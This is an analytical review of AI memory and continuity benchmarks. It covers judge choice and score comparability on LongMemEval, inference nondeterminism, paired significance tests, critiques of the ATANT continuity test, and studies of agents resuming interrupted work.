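To reduce Archivist's remaining errors, Chanhnourack tried having a model check each answer against the evidence and revise it if necessary. This verifier fixed three of 12 wrong answers that had looked fixable. Because a test on wrong answers cannot show whether the verifier spoils correct ones, Chanhnourack also ran it on 58 correct answers as a negative control. It revised 19 of them and made 11 wrong. At that rate it would spoil about 90 correct answers in a full run, so Chanhnourack rejected it.

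A control like this can miss smaller damage. Grok's maximum effort setting corrected nine of 25 wrong answers and spoiled none of 60 correct ones, but in two full passes it scored 461 and 465, against 476 and 474 for the high setting. It was spoiling about 3.4% of correct answers. At that rate, the chance of seeing no failures among 60 is 0.966⁶⁰, or about 13%, so a developer who wants to detect smaller harms needs more control questions.

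### Why quoted scores often cannot be compared

Developers often quote LongMemEval scores side by side even though the tests behind them differ, for example in their data. In September 2025 the maintainers released a cleaned version of the data, after finding that some sessions in the histories interfered with the correct answers. Chanhnourack used the cleaned version, as did Zhang and Sun, who warn that their results are not comparable with those in the original LongMemEval paper. Chronos reports a score of 478 for its memory system but does not say which version it used.

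The amount of history also differs between versions of the test. LongMemEval-M uses the same 500 questions, each with a history of about 500 sessions, or 1.5 million tokens. The "oracle" file contains only the sessions with evidence, an average of 1.9 per question, which removes most of the searching. The highest score that Chanhnourack found, 481 for a system called agentmemory V4, came from the oracle file, so it is not evidence that agentmemory V4 would beat Archivist or Chronos on LongMemEval-S.

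Some developers report an average of the category scores, with each category weighted equally, instead of the percentage of all questions answered correctly. Mastra, another memory developer, reports 94.87% this way, but its own counts add up to 468 of 500, or 93.6%. With the abstention questions folded into the other six categories, the preference category has 30 questions and the multi-session category has 133. One more correct preference answer therefore raises the average by 100/(6 × 30) = 0.56 points, while one more correct multi-session answer raises it by only 0.13. Either would raise the raw score by 0.2 points. OMEGA, a rival system, reports 95.4% using the same kind of average, and its raw count is 466. Its reported percentage is higher than Mastra's even though it answered two fewer questions correctly. OMEGA also used a different judge, GPT-4.1.

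Changes to the judge are common and often sit in an appendix. *MemFlow* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to save money and compared it with GPT-4o on 300 answers. They agreed on 85.7%. GPT-4o accepted 35 answers that the smaller model rejected, which leaves about eight disagreements the other way, so the choice of judge alone moved the score by about nine points. *MemFlow* expects GPT-4o to raise every system's score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. That does not follow, as *Where to Look and What to Use* (2026) shows by scoring the same answers from six systems with four judges:

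| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemLoc | 68.4 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| MemGAS | 60.2 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 58.2 |
| MemSkill | 59.1 | 55.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Memory-R1 | 45.6 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 41.2 |
| MemoryAgent | 42.8 | 41.8 | 43.4 | 39.8 |
| Mem0 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 40.4 | 38.4 |

MemLoc scores highest under every judge, by at least eight points. But MemGAS's lead over MemSkill grows from one point to five when GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the judge, and Memory-R1 and MemoryAgent swap ranks under two of the judges.

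The judge's prompt also matters. LongMemEval's standard prompt tells the judge to reject an answer that gives only part of the required information. *SimpleMem* (2026) instead tells GPT-4.1-mini to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". Taken literally, this instruction would allow "You saw several doctors" as an answer to the question above. *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (2026) also asks its judge to be generous, but requires the answer to include the gold answer's information. Its harness marks an answer correct if the judge's text contains "correct" and not "wrong", so a verdict of "incorrect" would count as a pass.

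Chanhnourack's scores have a milder version of this problem. The judging prompt for knowledge-update questions kept two sentences that the official prompt leaves out. When Chanhnourack judged the saved answers under both prompts, each pass had one more accepted answer under the official prompt. One answer is also the gap between 479 and Chronos's 478.

### Why a hosted model varies at temperature 0

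The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied between runs even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this kind of variation to ordinary rounding.

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can change its result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4 = 1,004, it rounds that to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8 = 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Language models keep more digits, but they repeatedly add thousands of numbers to produce a probability for each possible next token.

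The order of addition in those sums depends on how busy the server is. To save time, a server collects requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. In a large batch, each processor core can compute a whole sum. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the partial results, which changes the order of addition. Users cannot control how many other people are using the server, so the same prompt sent twice may be processed in batches of different sizes.

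Usually the difference in the probabilities is too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one is more probable. The model then writes a different token, and everything after it may change, because each new token depends on the text so far. For the question about the doctors, a reader might start by listing the visits in one run and by giving a total in the next, and make a mistake in only one of them.

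The computation that produces a model's output is repeatable for a given batch, so the variation comes from changes in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that the variation arises because processor cores finish in an unpredictable order. It ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result each time. Running an open-weight model on one's own machine removes the variation only if one also controls the batches.

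The remedy is batch-invariant inference, in which the software adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS, a group that develops the open-source model server SGLang, added this as an option. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes tests with 50 trials each on Qwen3-8B. Every test produced a single output with the option on, compared with as many as 18 different outputs in normal operation.

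The software runs more slowly because it can no longer choose the fastest way to split each sum. SGLang took 34% longer on average in September 2025, so an hour's run would take about an hour and 20 minutes. Thinking Machines Lab's first version had taken 61.5% longer. The delay is usually acceptable for a benchmark run, though it might not be for a busy commercial service. In September 2025, the option also did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, or models spread over many processors. A different processor or software version can still change the result, so anyone rerunning the test has to record both.

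### When the judge is withdrawn

OpenAI will stop serving LongMemEval's official judge on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It has published no reason for the shorter notice. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which many developers used in place of the official judge, will shut down on the same day. OpenAI's *Deprecations* already listed a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for an older GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024.

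After January, anyone can still calculate scores from saved verdicts, but most people won't be able to have the official judge, GPT-4o, grade a new system's answers, though OpenAI may offer dedicated access to a retired model in some cases. OpenAI recommends gpt-6-luna as the replacement. Scores from a new judge wouldn't be directly comparable with the old ones. To relate the two, developers need to run both judges on the same saved answers while GPT-4o is still available.

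Developers can avoid another forced change by choosing an open-weight judge, since they can keep a copy of the exact model file. Zhang and Sun tested Qwen3-32B on 2,000 LongMemEval-S answers, and it agreed with GPT-4o on 97.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.904. At that rate, the two judges would still disagree on 13 or 14 of 500 questions. In Zhang and Sun's results, changing the judge reduced one lead from 5.1 points to 3.6 and made it statistically insignificant. Qwen3-32B is therefore a reasonable judge for a new comparison, provided that it marks every system being compared. With batch-invariant inference on a fixed set-up, it should also give the same verdict on the same answer every time, although some verdicts will be wrong.

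### Testing a lead

Even with a steady reader and judge, one system may be ahead of another by luck. Comparing their answers question by question is a much better check for this than comparing totals. Chanhnourack ran GPT-6.1 Sol once with Archivist's full packets and once with a simpler baseline of at most ten sessions, on the same day and with the same judge. The full packets scored 474 and the baseline 454. The full packets got 23 questions right that the baseline got wrong, so both were right on 451 and only the baseline was right on another three.

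| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Full packets right | 451 | 23 |
| Full packets wrong | 3 | 23 |

The difference is 20 questions, or 4.0 percentage points. To estimate the uncertainty, Chanhnourack used a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly samples 500 questions from the set, with repeats allowed, and calculates the difference for each sample. The difference falls between 2.2 and 6.0 points in 95% of the samples. If the two totals had come from separate sets of questions, the usual formula would give a wider interval, from about 0.8 to 7.2 points. Pairing narrows the interval because both versions answered the same easy and hard questions.

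McNemar's test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 23 to 3 if the full packets made no difference. It leaves out the 474 questions on which both versions did equally well or badly, because they don't show which version is better. Under that assumption, each of the other 26 questions is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Of the 2²⁶ = 67,108,864 possible sequences of 26 tosses, 1 + 26 + 325 + 2,600 = 2,952 have three or fewer heads, a probability of 0.000044. Doubling this to allow for an equally lopsided result in favour of the baseline gives p = 0.00009, or about 0.0001, so luck is a poor explanation for the lead.

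On their second passes, Opus scored 475 and Grok 474, a one-question lead. Opus was right on 12 questions that Grok got wrong, and Grok was right on 11 that Opus got wrong. That is as even as a split of 23 questions can be, so p = 1. With 23 disagreements, one reader would have to win at least 17 to 6, a lead of 11 questions, for p to fall below 0.05. Nobody can run this test on Archivist's 479 against Chronos's 478, because Chronos has published no verdicts for individual questions. Even a high p-value wouldn't prove the systems equal, since 500 questions may be too few to show a small difference.

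McNemar's test also cannot show why one version leads. The full packets contain more sessions than the baseline, and many also have the index and instructions for using it. For 34 questions, the baseline lacked at least one session of evidence. The model answered 11 of these correctly with the baseline and 29 with the full packets, which accounts for 18 of the 23 gains and none of the losses. On the other 466 questions, it answered 443 correctly with the baseline and 445 with the full packets. The extra sessions were probably what helped, but Chanhnourack split the questions this way after seeing the results and has not yet tested the parts of the packets separately. Each version was also run only once, on a hosted model that OpenAI could have changed between the two runs.

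### What the audit cannot establish

Chanhnourack developed and tested Archivist on the same 500 questions, with no holdout set reserved for a final test. The scores may therefore be higher than Archivist would get on new questions, and the p-value of 0.0001 does not account for this. The only evidence from other questions comes from LoCoMo, where the full packets raised token F1 by 2.0 points in one pass when the whole response was scored, but the gain disappeared when only the final answer line was scored.

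Chanhnourack also checked LongMemEval's answer key, but only for the questions Grok had failed, and found one clear error (a gold answer of "15 weeks" for two events 81 days apart) and seven disputable cases. Because the check was partial, it can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole key, as Penfield Labs' full check of LoCoMo can. No independent person checked the judge's verdicts or the disputed gold answers.

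Outsiders can re-score the saved answers, at least until January, and can give the published packets to a new reader. But Chanhnourack has not released the code that searches the histories and builds the packets, so outsiders cannot run Archivist's memory on a history of their own. They also cannot repeat the 479 pass exactly, because each request to Opus included about 60,000 characters of Chanhnourack's personal instructions and settings, and Chanhnourack did not save the complete requests.

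## ATANT: a continuity test scored without a language model

LongMemEval will lose its official judge when OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o in January. ATANT (Automated Test for Acceptance of Narrative Truth), a continuity test from April 2026, avoids this problem by checking every answer with fixed code. Samuel Tanguturi wrote it at Kenotic Labs, which develops what it calls a continuity layer for AI systems. The test has 250 stories from six areas of life, each told through conversations, and 1,835 questions about them.

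### Seven properties and ten checkpoints

Tanguturi breaks continuity down into seven properties:

| Property | What the system must do | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Keep its state through a shutdown or restart | Systems that store nothing between sessions |
| Update handling | Revise what is true now and keep the history | Logs that only ever add records |
| Temporal ordering | Know when things happened, in what order, and which are still active | Searches that ignore time |
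| Disambiguation | Keep separate stories apart | One running context that mixes everything |
| Reconstruction | Describe a whole situation | Looking up single facts |
| Model independence | Keep state that works with any language model | State written for one particular model |
| Operational usefulness | Work in several fields without redesign | Products for a single field |

In *The Continuity Layer*, Tanguturi (2026) insists on all seven properties and argues that a system with only six "is something else". The list came from building a continuity system, running it on hundreds of stories and seeing what broke when a property was missing, so it reflects the problems one developer encountered with one design. For example, none of the seven requires an agent to resume an interrupted task.

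Ten checkpoints follow a fact as it is written to the store and read back. To test persistence, the tester shuts the program down after entering the facts and restarts it before asking any questions. The seventh checkpoint tests whether the system can find several records when a question needs them, and the eighth tests the final answer. The ninth covers dates, sequence and whether a new fact has replaced an old one. When a system fails a question, its developer can use the checkpoints to find where the fact was lost, much as with MemFail.

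ATANT also works as a conformance suite, a set of tests that a system must pass before it may claim a capability. It has four compliance levels, which depend on how many stories the system handles and whether it stores them separately or together. Tanguturi lists these results for NURA, Kenotic Labs' own memory system:

| Level | Stories | Storage | Questions NURA passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 50 | Separate | No separate figure, but implied by Stress |
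| Stress | 250 | Separate | 1,835 of 1,835 (100%) |
| Cumulative | 50 | Together | 304 of 304 (100%) |
| Scale | 250 | Together | 1,761 of 1,835 (96%) |

On ATANT's GitHub page, every level requires 100% on the eighth checkpoint and nothing on the other nine. The same page lists gold for 100%, silver for 95–99% and bronze for 90–94%, so it is unclear whether NURA's 96% fails the Scale level or earns silver. The page's results cover only the eighth checkpoint, so both the levels and the results depend on how that checkpoint is scored.

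### One story through the answer check

The eighth checkpoint passes an answer that contains every expected keyword. For example, the nurse from the first section could be the subject of a short ATANT story. In June she mentions the hospital job. The tester then restarts the program and asks, "What is her job now?" The expected keywords might be "hospital" and "nurse". The table compares ATANT's rule with the substring match used on LoCoMo, which looks for the whole gold answer, "hospital nurse", as one continuous string.

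| Answer | Correct? | ATANT's keywords | Whole gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is now a nurse at a hospital | Yes | Pass | Reject |
| She has joined the staff of an infirmary, caring for patients on a ward | Yes | Fail | Reject |
| She gave up being a hospital nurse to work in a school | No | Pass | Accept |
| School nurse (March), hospital nurse (June) | Does not choose | Pass | Accept |
| She works in hospitality and has a child at nursery | No | Pass | Reject |

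The first row shows the advantage of separate keywords: the words can come in any order. But the rule still matches substrings, so in the last row it finds "hospital" inside "hospitality" and "nurse" inside "nursery". In the companion paper, which compares ATANT with other benchmarks, Tanguturi criticizes LoCoMo's substring matching, and that criticism applies to ATANT too.

The fourth answer is the most serious problem because the system copied out both records. If extra text is not penalized, a system that returned everything in its store would pass every question whose keywords appear in the original conversation. Uddin and colleagues' Memora avoids this by subtracting points for obsolete facts. ATANT could do the same with a list of forbidden words for each question. It could also include a negative control that returns the whole store, to show how many questions a system can pass without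 selecting anything.

The rule can also miss the distinction between memory and continuity that ATANT is meant to draw. Tanguturi illustrates this distinction with a user whose sister, Mia, interviews at Google in May, gets an offer in June, accepts it in July and starts in August. Asked about Mia in September, a memory system recites the old events, while a continuity system replies that she works at Google, started a few weeks ago and is no longer a source of worry. A full list of the dated events would also contain "Google" and "started", so a keyword check on those words would pass both replies. The companion paper accepts part of this objection, giving ATANT only half a mark for reconstruction because the answer check looks for keywords and does not test coherence.

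ATANT scores answers with fixed code, which avoids the changing verdicts of an LLM judge. Tanguturi goes further, saying that doing without a language model makes the results deterministic and reproducible. That could be true of NURA, which answers ATANT's questions without a language model, but a system that uses one for its notes or answers can still give different results from run to run.

### Why 250 stories together are harder than one

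If the nurse's story is the only one in the store, a search for a job can find only her two jobs. With 250 stories stored together, it may find dozens, some held by people with similar names or troubles. The system has to work out whose job the question is about before it can choose the latest record. Tanguturi treats this 250-story test as the main one, and it is the best part of ATANT's design.

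The separate test acts as a control for the full test. NURA answered all 1,835 questions correctly when it held one story at a time and missed 74 when it held all of them. If the software was otherwise the same, the other stories must have caused all 74 errors. The error rate also seems to increase with the size of the store. At the full test's error rate of 4%, NURA would have missed about 12 of the 304 questions in the 50-story test, but it missed none.

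The errors behind the 96% score were spread across many stories. NURA got every question right for only about 210 of the 250 stories, or 84%. If each story were a different person's life, about one person in six would have received at least one wrong answer.

NURA's design helps to explain why it does fairly well. According to Tanguturi, it splits each conversation into five kinds of record, or traces: what happened, how it felt, when it was, who was involved and what pattern it fits. To answer a question, it gives each trace a score by multiplying seven numbers:

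Score = E × P × T × F × I × C × R

E is the similarity in meaning between the trace and the question, and P is how well the trace matches the relation the question asks about. T is how current the trace is, F its frequency, I its importance, C the system's confidence in it and R its closeness to the people involved. Suppose the March record about the nurse has an E of 1 but a T of only 0.1, the June record has 0.5 for both, and the other five values are all 1. Multiplying gives 0.1 for March and 0.25 for June, so the new job ranks first. Adding E and T would give 1.1 and 1.0, and the old job would rank first. Multiplication therefore keeps outdated facts from ranking high just because they resemble the question, though it could also rank the right record too low when someone asks about the past.

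It is less clear how well the shared store represents real use. Most memory products give each user a separate store, and Tanguturi wants the data to stay on the user's device. Confusion is more likely to arise within one user's store, for example when the user has two sisters who are both looking for work. ATANT's 250 stories could be easier or harder to tell apart than the two sisters, depending on how much the stories' names and events overlap.

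The answer check may also miss some of the mixing of different people's facts that the shared store is supposed to expose. For example, "She is a hospital nurse and is moving to Leeds" passes even if someone else is the one moving to Leeds. The check catches the error only when another person's facts replace the expected words in the answer.

### One author for the test and the system

Tanguturi wrote the stories, the questions, the scoring rule and the system that scored 100%. The system first scored 58% and reached 100% after five rounds of testing, with the failures fixed between rounds. Fixing failures this way is sensible software development, but it makes the final score a poor predictor of how the system would do on new stories. Chanhnourack's Archivist has the same weakness on LongMemEval, although other people wrote that benchmark's questions.

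With a single author, the answer key may also favor the system unintentionally. NURA has no language model to rephrase the original conversation, so it probably reuses the same words, and keywords taken from that conversation would match its answers well. A competing system that uses a language model might say "infirmary" instead of the expected keyword and fail. Testing NURA on fifty new stories, with keywords chosen by someone who had never seen its output, would show how much of the 100% depends on this shared wording.

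Kenotic Labs also has a commercial interest in ATANT. Tanguturi argues that whoever defines a new category of product tends to own it, and describes ATANT as the definition of this one. In the same essay, Tanguturi calls the makers of Mem0, Zep and MemGPT "eventual customers", who would license Kenotic Labs' layer and use ATANT to prove that their products work. The companion paper recommends that anyone claiming continuity in published work report an ATANT compliance level. This commercial interest makes independent runs more important, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

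No independent run seems to have been published. As of June 2026, ATANT's GitHub page listed results only for NURA. The companion paper says Tanguturi had not run Mem0, Zep, Letta or any other outside system on the test. The paper defers those runs to version 2.0, partly because the new checkpoints will need the other developers' cooperation.

Outsiders have some of what they need to reproduce the test. In April, Tanguturi promised to release the stories in stages, and by June was offering the full set on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The GitHub page describes the project as open but reserves all rights and refers readers to a licence file. It lists documents, example stories and the licence, but no harness or saved answers. In April, Kenotic Labs had three public projects on GitHub (ATANT, the company's profile page and its website), and NURA was not among them.

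An outside team can therefore test its own system on the stories if it writes a harness from the specification. It cannot re-score NURA's answers or rerun NURA, so Tanguturi's own report is the only evidence for the 96%. This is odd for a benchmark whose main appeal is a scoring rule that anyone could apply exactly.

### What the 8.8% on LoCoMo shows

Tanguturi also ran NURA on three of LoCoMo's ten conversations, which contain 476 of its 1,986 questions. NURA scored 8.8%, or about 42 correct answers. The companion paper compares this with NURA's 96% on ATANT and argues that the scores could not differ by 87 points if both benchmarks measured the same property. It does not present the two scores as evidence that NURA is better than other systems.

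The argument fails because two tests of the same property can give very different scores if one of them is badly scored or the system has trained for only one. A student who had practised a single French exam for months might get 96% on it and 9% on another, even though both exams test French.

NURA's low score on LoCoMo has several possible causes. The empty-answer bug in Mem0's harness affects only about 22% of LoCoMo's questions, so it can't explain most of the gap. The rejection of correct paraphrases may have lowered the score a good deal more. NURA could also be poor at conversations unlike the ones it was developed on. That would be a problem for Tanguturi, because the seventh property requires a continuity system to work in different fields without redesign, and LoCoMo consists of friends chatting about their lives. Many of its questions are about when something happened, and a system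 with good temporal ordering should be able to answer them.

Having people read the 430 or so answers that LoCoMo's rule rejected could help to settle this. If most were correct, the scoring rule would be to blame, but if most were wrong, NURA would have a real weakness that ATANT had missed. Running several other memory systems on both benchmarks would also help, since one system's scores cannot show whether the two tests generally rank systems differently. Tanguturi plans to run the rest of LoCoMo once the empty-answer bug is fixed, but argues that the complaint about paraphrases will hold either way.

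### Seven benchmarks against seven properties

The companion paper makes the broader claim that no earlier benchmark measures continuity. It scores seven earlier benchmarks against the seven properties, giving one mark if a benchmark tests the property, half a mark if it tests a weak substitute, and zero otherwise. None of the benchmarks gets a full mark for any property.

| Benchmark | Half marks | Total out of 7 |
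|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Temporal ordering, disambiguation | 1.0 |
| Zep's evaluation | Persistence, disambiguation | 1.0 |
| MemoryBench, a test of memory and continual learning | Persistence | 0.5 |
| MemGPT/Letta, tests of how agents use memory tools | Operational usefulness | 0.5 |
| LongMemEval | None | 0 |
| BEAM, a test with conversations of up to 10 million tokens | None | 0 |
| RULER, a stress test of context windows | None | 0 |

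The paper correctly reports a mean of 0.43, but its median of 1.0 is wrong. The totals are 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so the median is 0.5. The mistake probably came from counting each half mark as a whole property, which gives a median of 1.0. It makes the other benchmarks look slightly better, so it is unlikely to have been an attempt to discredit them.

Some of the zeros matter more than this slip. The paper gives LongMemEval a zero for update handling on the grounds that the old and new facts sit in a single prompt. That is true when a model reads the whole history at once, but Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *LongMemEval* so that a system receives the dated sessions one at a time and answers after the last. When they tried it on ChatGPT and on Coze, another assistant, people typed in each session separately and asked the question in a new one. The old fact then arrives in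 one session and its replacement in a later one, which provides the two separate writes before the question that Tanguturi says a test of updates needs.

LongMemEval still doesn't fully meet Tanguturi's definition, because its update questions normally ask only for the current fact and not for what changed. It also has no deliberate restart. It would be fair to give it half a mark for updates and another half for temporal ordering, since LoCoMo gets half a mark for its questions about dates and LongMemEval has such questions too.

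The zero for BEAM is harder to defend. The companion paper says that BEAM does not test updates at all, but *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) lists information update as one of the benchmark's ten abilities. BEAM has 200 update questions, two for each of its 100 conversations, and each is based on an initial fact and its later revision. It also tests contradictions, summaries and the order of events, and summarizing a long conversation is at least close to reconstruction. Tanguturi's claim about persistence is better supported, because BEAM adds each question as the next turn of the same conversation.

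Zep's row has a different problem. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) tests the product on a benchmark called Deep Memory Retrieval, and the paper's summary on Hugging Face adds LongMemEval. The table gives this evaluation a full point but gives one of the tests in it zero. A benchmark should get credit for what it tests, but the half marks seem to be partly for Zep's product, because the stated reasons are that its storage persists and that its design supports telling people apart.

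Tanguturi also scores ATANT generously, at 6.0 out of 7. One of those points is for model independence, which Kenotic Labs sums up as "One model writes. Another reads." The companion paper says that testing it requires writing with one model and reading with another. ATANT gets the full point because its evaluation uses no language model. That shows that NURA can work without one, but not that two different models could share its memory.

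Tanguturi replies to such objections that the marks involve judgement and that changing a few would not affect the overall picture, which is partly right. With the half marks suggested above for LongMemEval, and three for BEAM (updates, temporal ordering and reconstruction), the mean rises from 0.43 to 0.79 and the median really is 1.0. No benchmark on the list comes close to covering all seven properties. But the changes undermine the paper's more specific claim that no public benchmark before ATANT tested updates as part of continuity. The low totals also depend on a list of properties that Tanguturi drew up while building NURA and that the other benchmarks' developers were not trying to cover.

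Even a perfect ATANT score cannot yet establish continuity under the rule that a system needs all seven properties, because the test only partly covers reconstruction and operational usefulness. Tanguturi plans to close both gaps in version 2.0 by adding stories from clinics and libraries, and checkpoints for whether an answer is coherent and says what has changed. The companion paper says that judging reconstruction requires an LLM judge or a human rater. It also says that existing benchmarks avoid both for the sake of reproducibility, although LongMemEval and BEAM use LLM judges. If version 2.0 also uses an LLM judge, its scores will be vulnerable, as theirs are, to changes in the judge's verdicts and to the model being withdrawn.

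## ContinuityBench and Handoff Debt: resuming interrupted work

ATANT tests whether stored facts survive a restart, but not whether an agent can finish an interrupted job, such as booking the nurse's five courses when the work stopped after the second. Several benchmarks from 2026 test this by deliberately interrupting agents.

### Stopping a run and resuming it

These benchmarks reuse tasks that already have a checker. The basic procedure has four steps:

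1. An agent starts the task, and the harness logs everything it does.
2. The harness stops the agent at a defined point and freezes the environment, such as the files or the database, as the agent left it.
3. A successor, which may use the same model or a different one, receives the original request, the frozen environment and a set amount of information about the earlier work.
4. The source benchmark's own checker scores the final result.

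The harness can repeat the last two steps from the same frozen state, giving the successor different information each time. One successor might see only the nurse's bookings, another a short note and a third the complete log. If successors with the note do consistently better over many tasks, the note must have helped.

The checker has to look for repeated actions as well as missing ones. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. Its successor must not pay again or declare the job finished before sending the receipt. A checker that only confirmed payment would miss both mistakes.

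Results also depend on where the harness stops the first agent. *AgentBaton* (2026), a study of handing work from a strong model to a cheaper one, describes a coding task in which the cheaper model failed when the handoff came 45% of the way through, because file paths with spaces still caused errors. It succeeded when the handoff came at 60%, after the strong model had fixed those paths. If a benchmark uses only one stopping point per task, readers could easily mistake a failure caused by that stopping point for a general inability to resume work.

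### ContinuityBench

*ContinuityBench* (ICML 2026) interrupts tasks from the existing benchmarks tau-bench (customer service with a simulated customer), AppWorld (errands in simulated apps) and TerminalBench (command-line work). With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash as the agents, interruption reduced average success by about a third, from 41.7% to 28.0%. Pandey's *ContinuityBench* (2026) is a different benchmark, about switching between model providers when one fails.

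The successor receives either no account of the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus the full history of actions. The summary alone did better than the summary plus history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption setting. This is weak evidence that the summary alone is better, because a fair coin lands heads at least 11 times in 18 about 24% of the time. The result does count against the assumption that more information always helps, since the successors with the history also had the summary.

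*ContinuityBench* names three ways in which recovery fails. In the nurse's case, they would probably look like this:

- **Conversational frame drift:** the successor loses its place in the conversation and asks the nurse which courses she wants, although she has already chosen.
- **Recovery churn:** it keeps checking the existing bookings and retracing earlier steps instead of booking the third course.
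- **Over-steering from richer context:** it follows the old log too closely, for example by returning to a course provider that the first agent had tried and rejected.

A pass-or-fail score counts all three as the same failure, though they need different remedies. A better note might prevent the first two, but a longer note could make the third worse.

### Handoff Debt

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, studied interrupted coding work in much more detail. They took 75 of the longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults introduced in the first section. An open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, began each task, and the harness picked out up to three moments in its log:

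| Handoff point | Number |
|---|---|
| After the first edit to the program's source code | 75 |
| After the first test or other check that follows an edit | 75 |
| After the first edit that follows a failed check | 31 |

At each of these 181 points, a successor took over with the original task and the files. It received either no further information, the full event log, a free-form summary, or structured notes with fixed fields for the files changed, the latest test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next step. Three successor models each ran all four conditions at every point, for a total of 181 × 4 × 3 = 2,172 runs.

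The table gives the share of runs that passed the official tests, followed by the median number of agent events. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

| View | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 | 34.3%, 175 |
| Full log | 52.5%, 41 | 49.2%, 21 | 49.2%, 73 |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 123 |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 | 43.6%, 39 | 44.8%, 125 |

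Information about the earlier work cut the median number of events by 20% to 59% and cut the total number of tokens the successor read by 42% to 63%. The full log makes the first prompt about 12 times as long as the files-only prompt, but the successor still reads fewer tokens overall because it explores less and so sends fewer requests.

The typical saving in events is probably smaller than these percentages. They compare the median of one group of runs with the median of another, while KC and Budathoki's confidence intervals use the saving within each matched pair. Suppose three takeovers need 50, 100 and 200 events without notes and 50, 60 and 160 with them. The median falls by 40%, but the average saving per takeover is only 20%. Each of the nine headline reductions lies above its own 95% interval. For Gemma with structured notes, the headline is 20% and the interval is 1% to 18%. Every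 interval still shows a saving, so the direction of the effect is much better established than its size.

### Why effort counts as well as success

KC and Budathoki use "handoff debt" for the extra work a successor has to do because the first agent left too little explanation. Two successors may both pass the tests, even if one continues at once and the other needs a hundred steps to find out what the first agent changed and why. Both count equally toward the success rate, although the second costs more and takes longer.

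Low effort isn't always good, however, because a successor that relies on a mistaken note and stops early also produces few events. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) sorts pairs of runs by outcome before comparing their token use. Its benchmark interrupts web tasks with new instructions. When Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded both with and without an added instruction, the interrupted runs used 188 fewer tokens on average. When it failed both times, they used 2,624 more. The overall average, an increase of 1,699 tokens, hides this difference.

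KC and Budathoki also don't count the tokens used to write the notes. Those tokens can cancel the saving if only one successor uses the notes. In a small simulation, *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) found that a note shortened the resuming prompt from 8,308 tokens to 639. But the whole job, including writing the note, took 10,978 tokens, compared with 9,401 for rereading the history.

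*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes effort in the success rate by limiting the successor to the number of actions the original run had left. If a successful run took 30 actions and the harness stops it after 15, a successor that uses five to work out where the task stands has ten left for work that originally took 15. Average success was 56.7% on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three. The tight limit may explain some of this drop, since even a well-informed successor can need a few more actions than the original run.

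### What the solved rates include

The gains in solved tasks are less certain than the savings in effort. The full log raised the solve rate by 6.1 percentage points for Qwen, 6.6 for Gemma and 14.9 for Devstral. Notes clearly helped only Devstral, by about ten points. The evidence for the smaller gains is also weaker than their p-values of about 0.03 suggest, because the significance tests treat the 181 handoff points as independent even though they come from only 75 tasks.

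A large part of each solved rate comes from work the first agent had already finished. At 61 of the 181 points, the code already passed the official tests, and the successor only had to avoid breaking it. Qwen succeeded 84 times when given only the files, and 54 of those successes were at such points. On the 110 points with unfinished work, it succeeded 23.6% of the time with only the files and 28.2% with its best view. Devstral solved 27 more takeovers with the full log than without it, but in 11 of those 27 it only left finished work intact. A benchmark of resumption should report results for finished and unfinished work separately, as KC and Budathoki do in an appendix.

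The structured notes have a field that labels the state of the work, such as "unresolved". The official tests define the same categories, so a label taken from those tests would give away part of the answer. KC and Budathoki say the notes contain nothing from the hidden tests. The summary notes lack this field and did about as well, so the field probably made little difference.

In KC and Budathoki's study, the full log gave the highest solved rate for all three successors, while in *ContinuityBench* adding the history to a summary often made results worse. These findings are compatible, because KC and Budathoki never tested a summary and a log together, and they used different models and only coding tasks. In their study, one task was solved only with the full log, and another only with the structured notes, because the notes identified the bug, the relevant test and a doubt about the first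 agent's partial fix. Full logs sometimes distracted the successor with old dead ends, and compressed notes sometimes left out the exact test command it needed.

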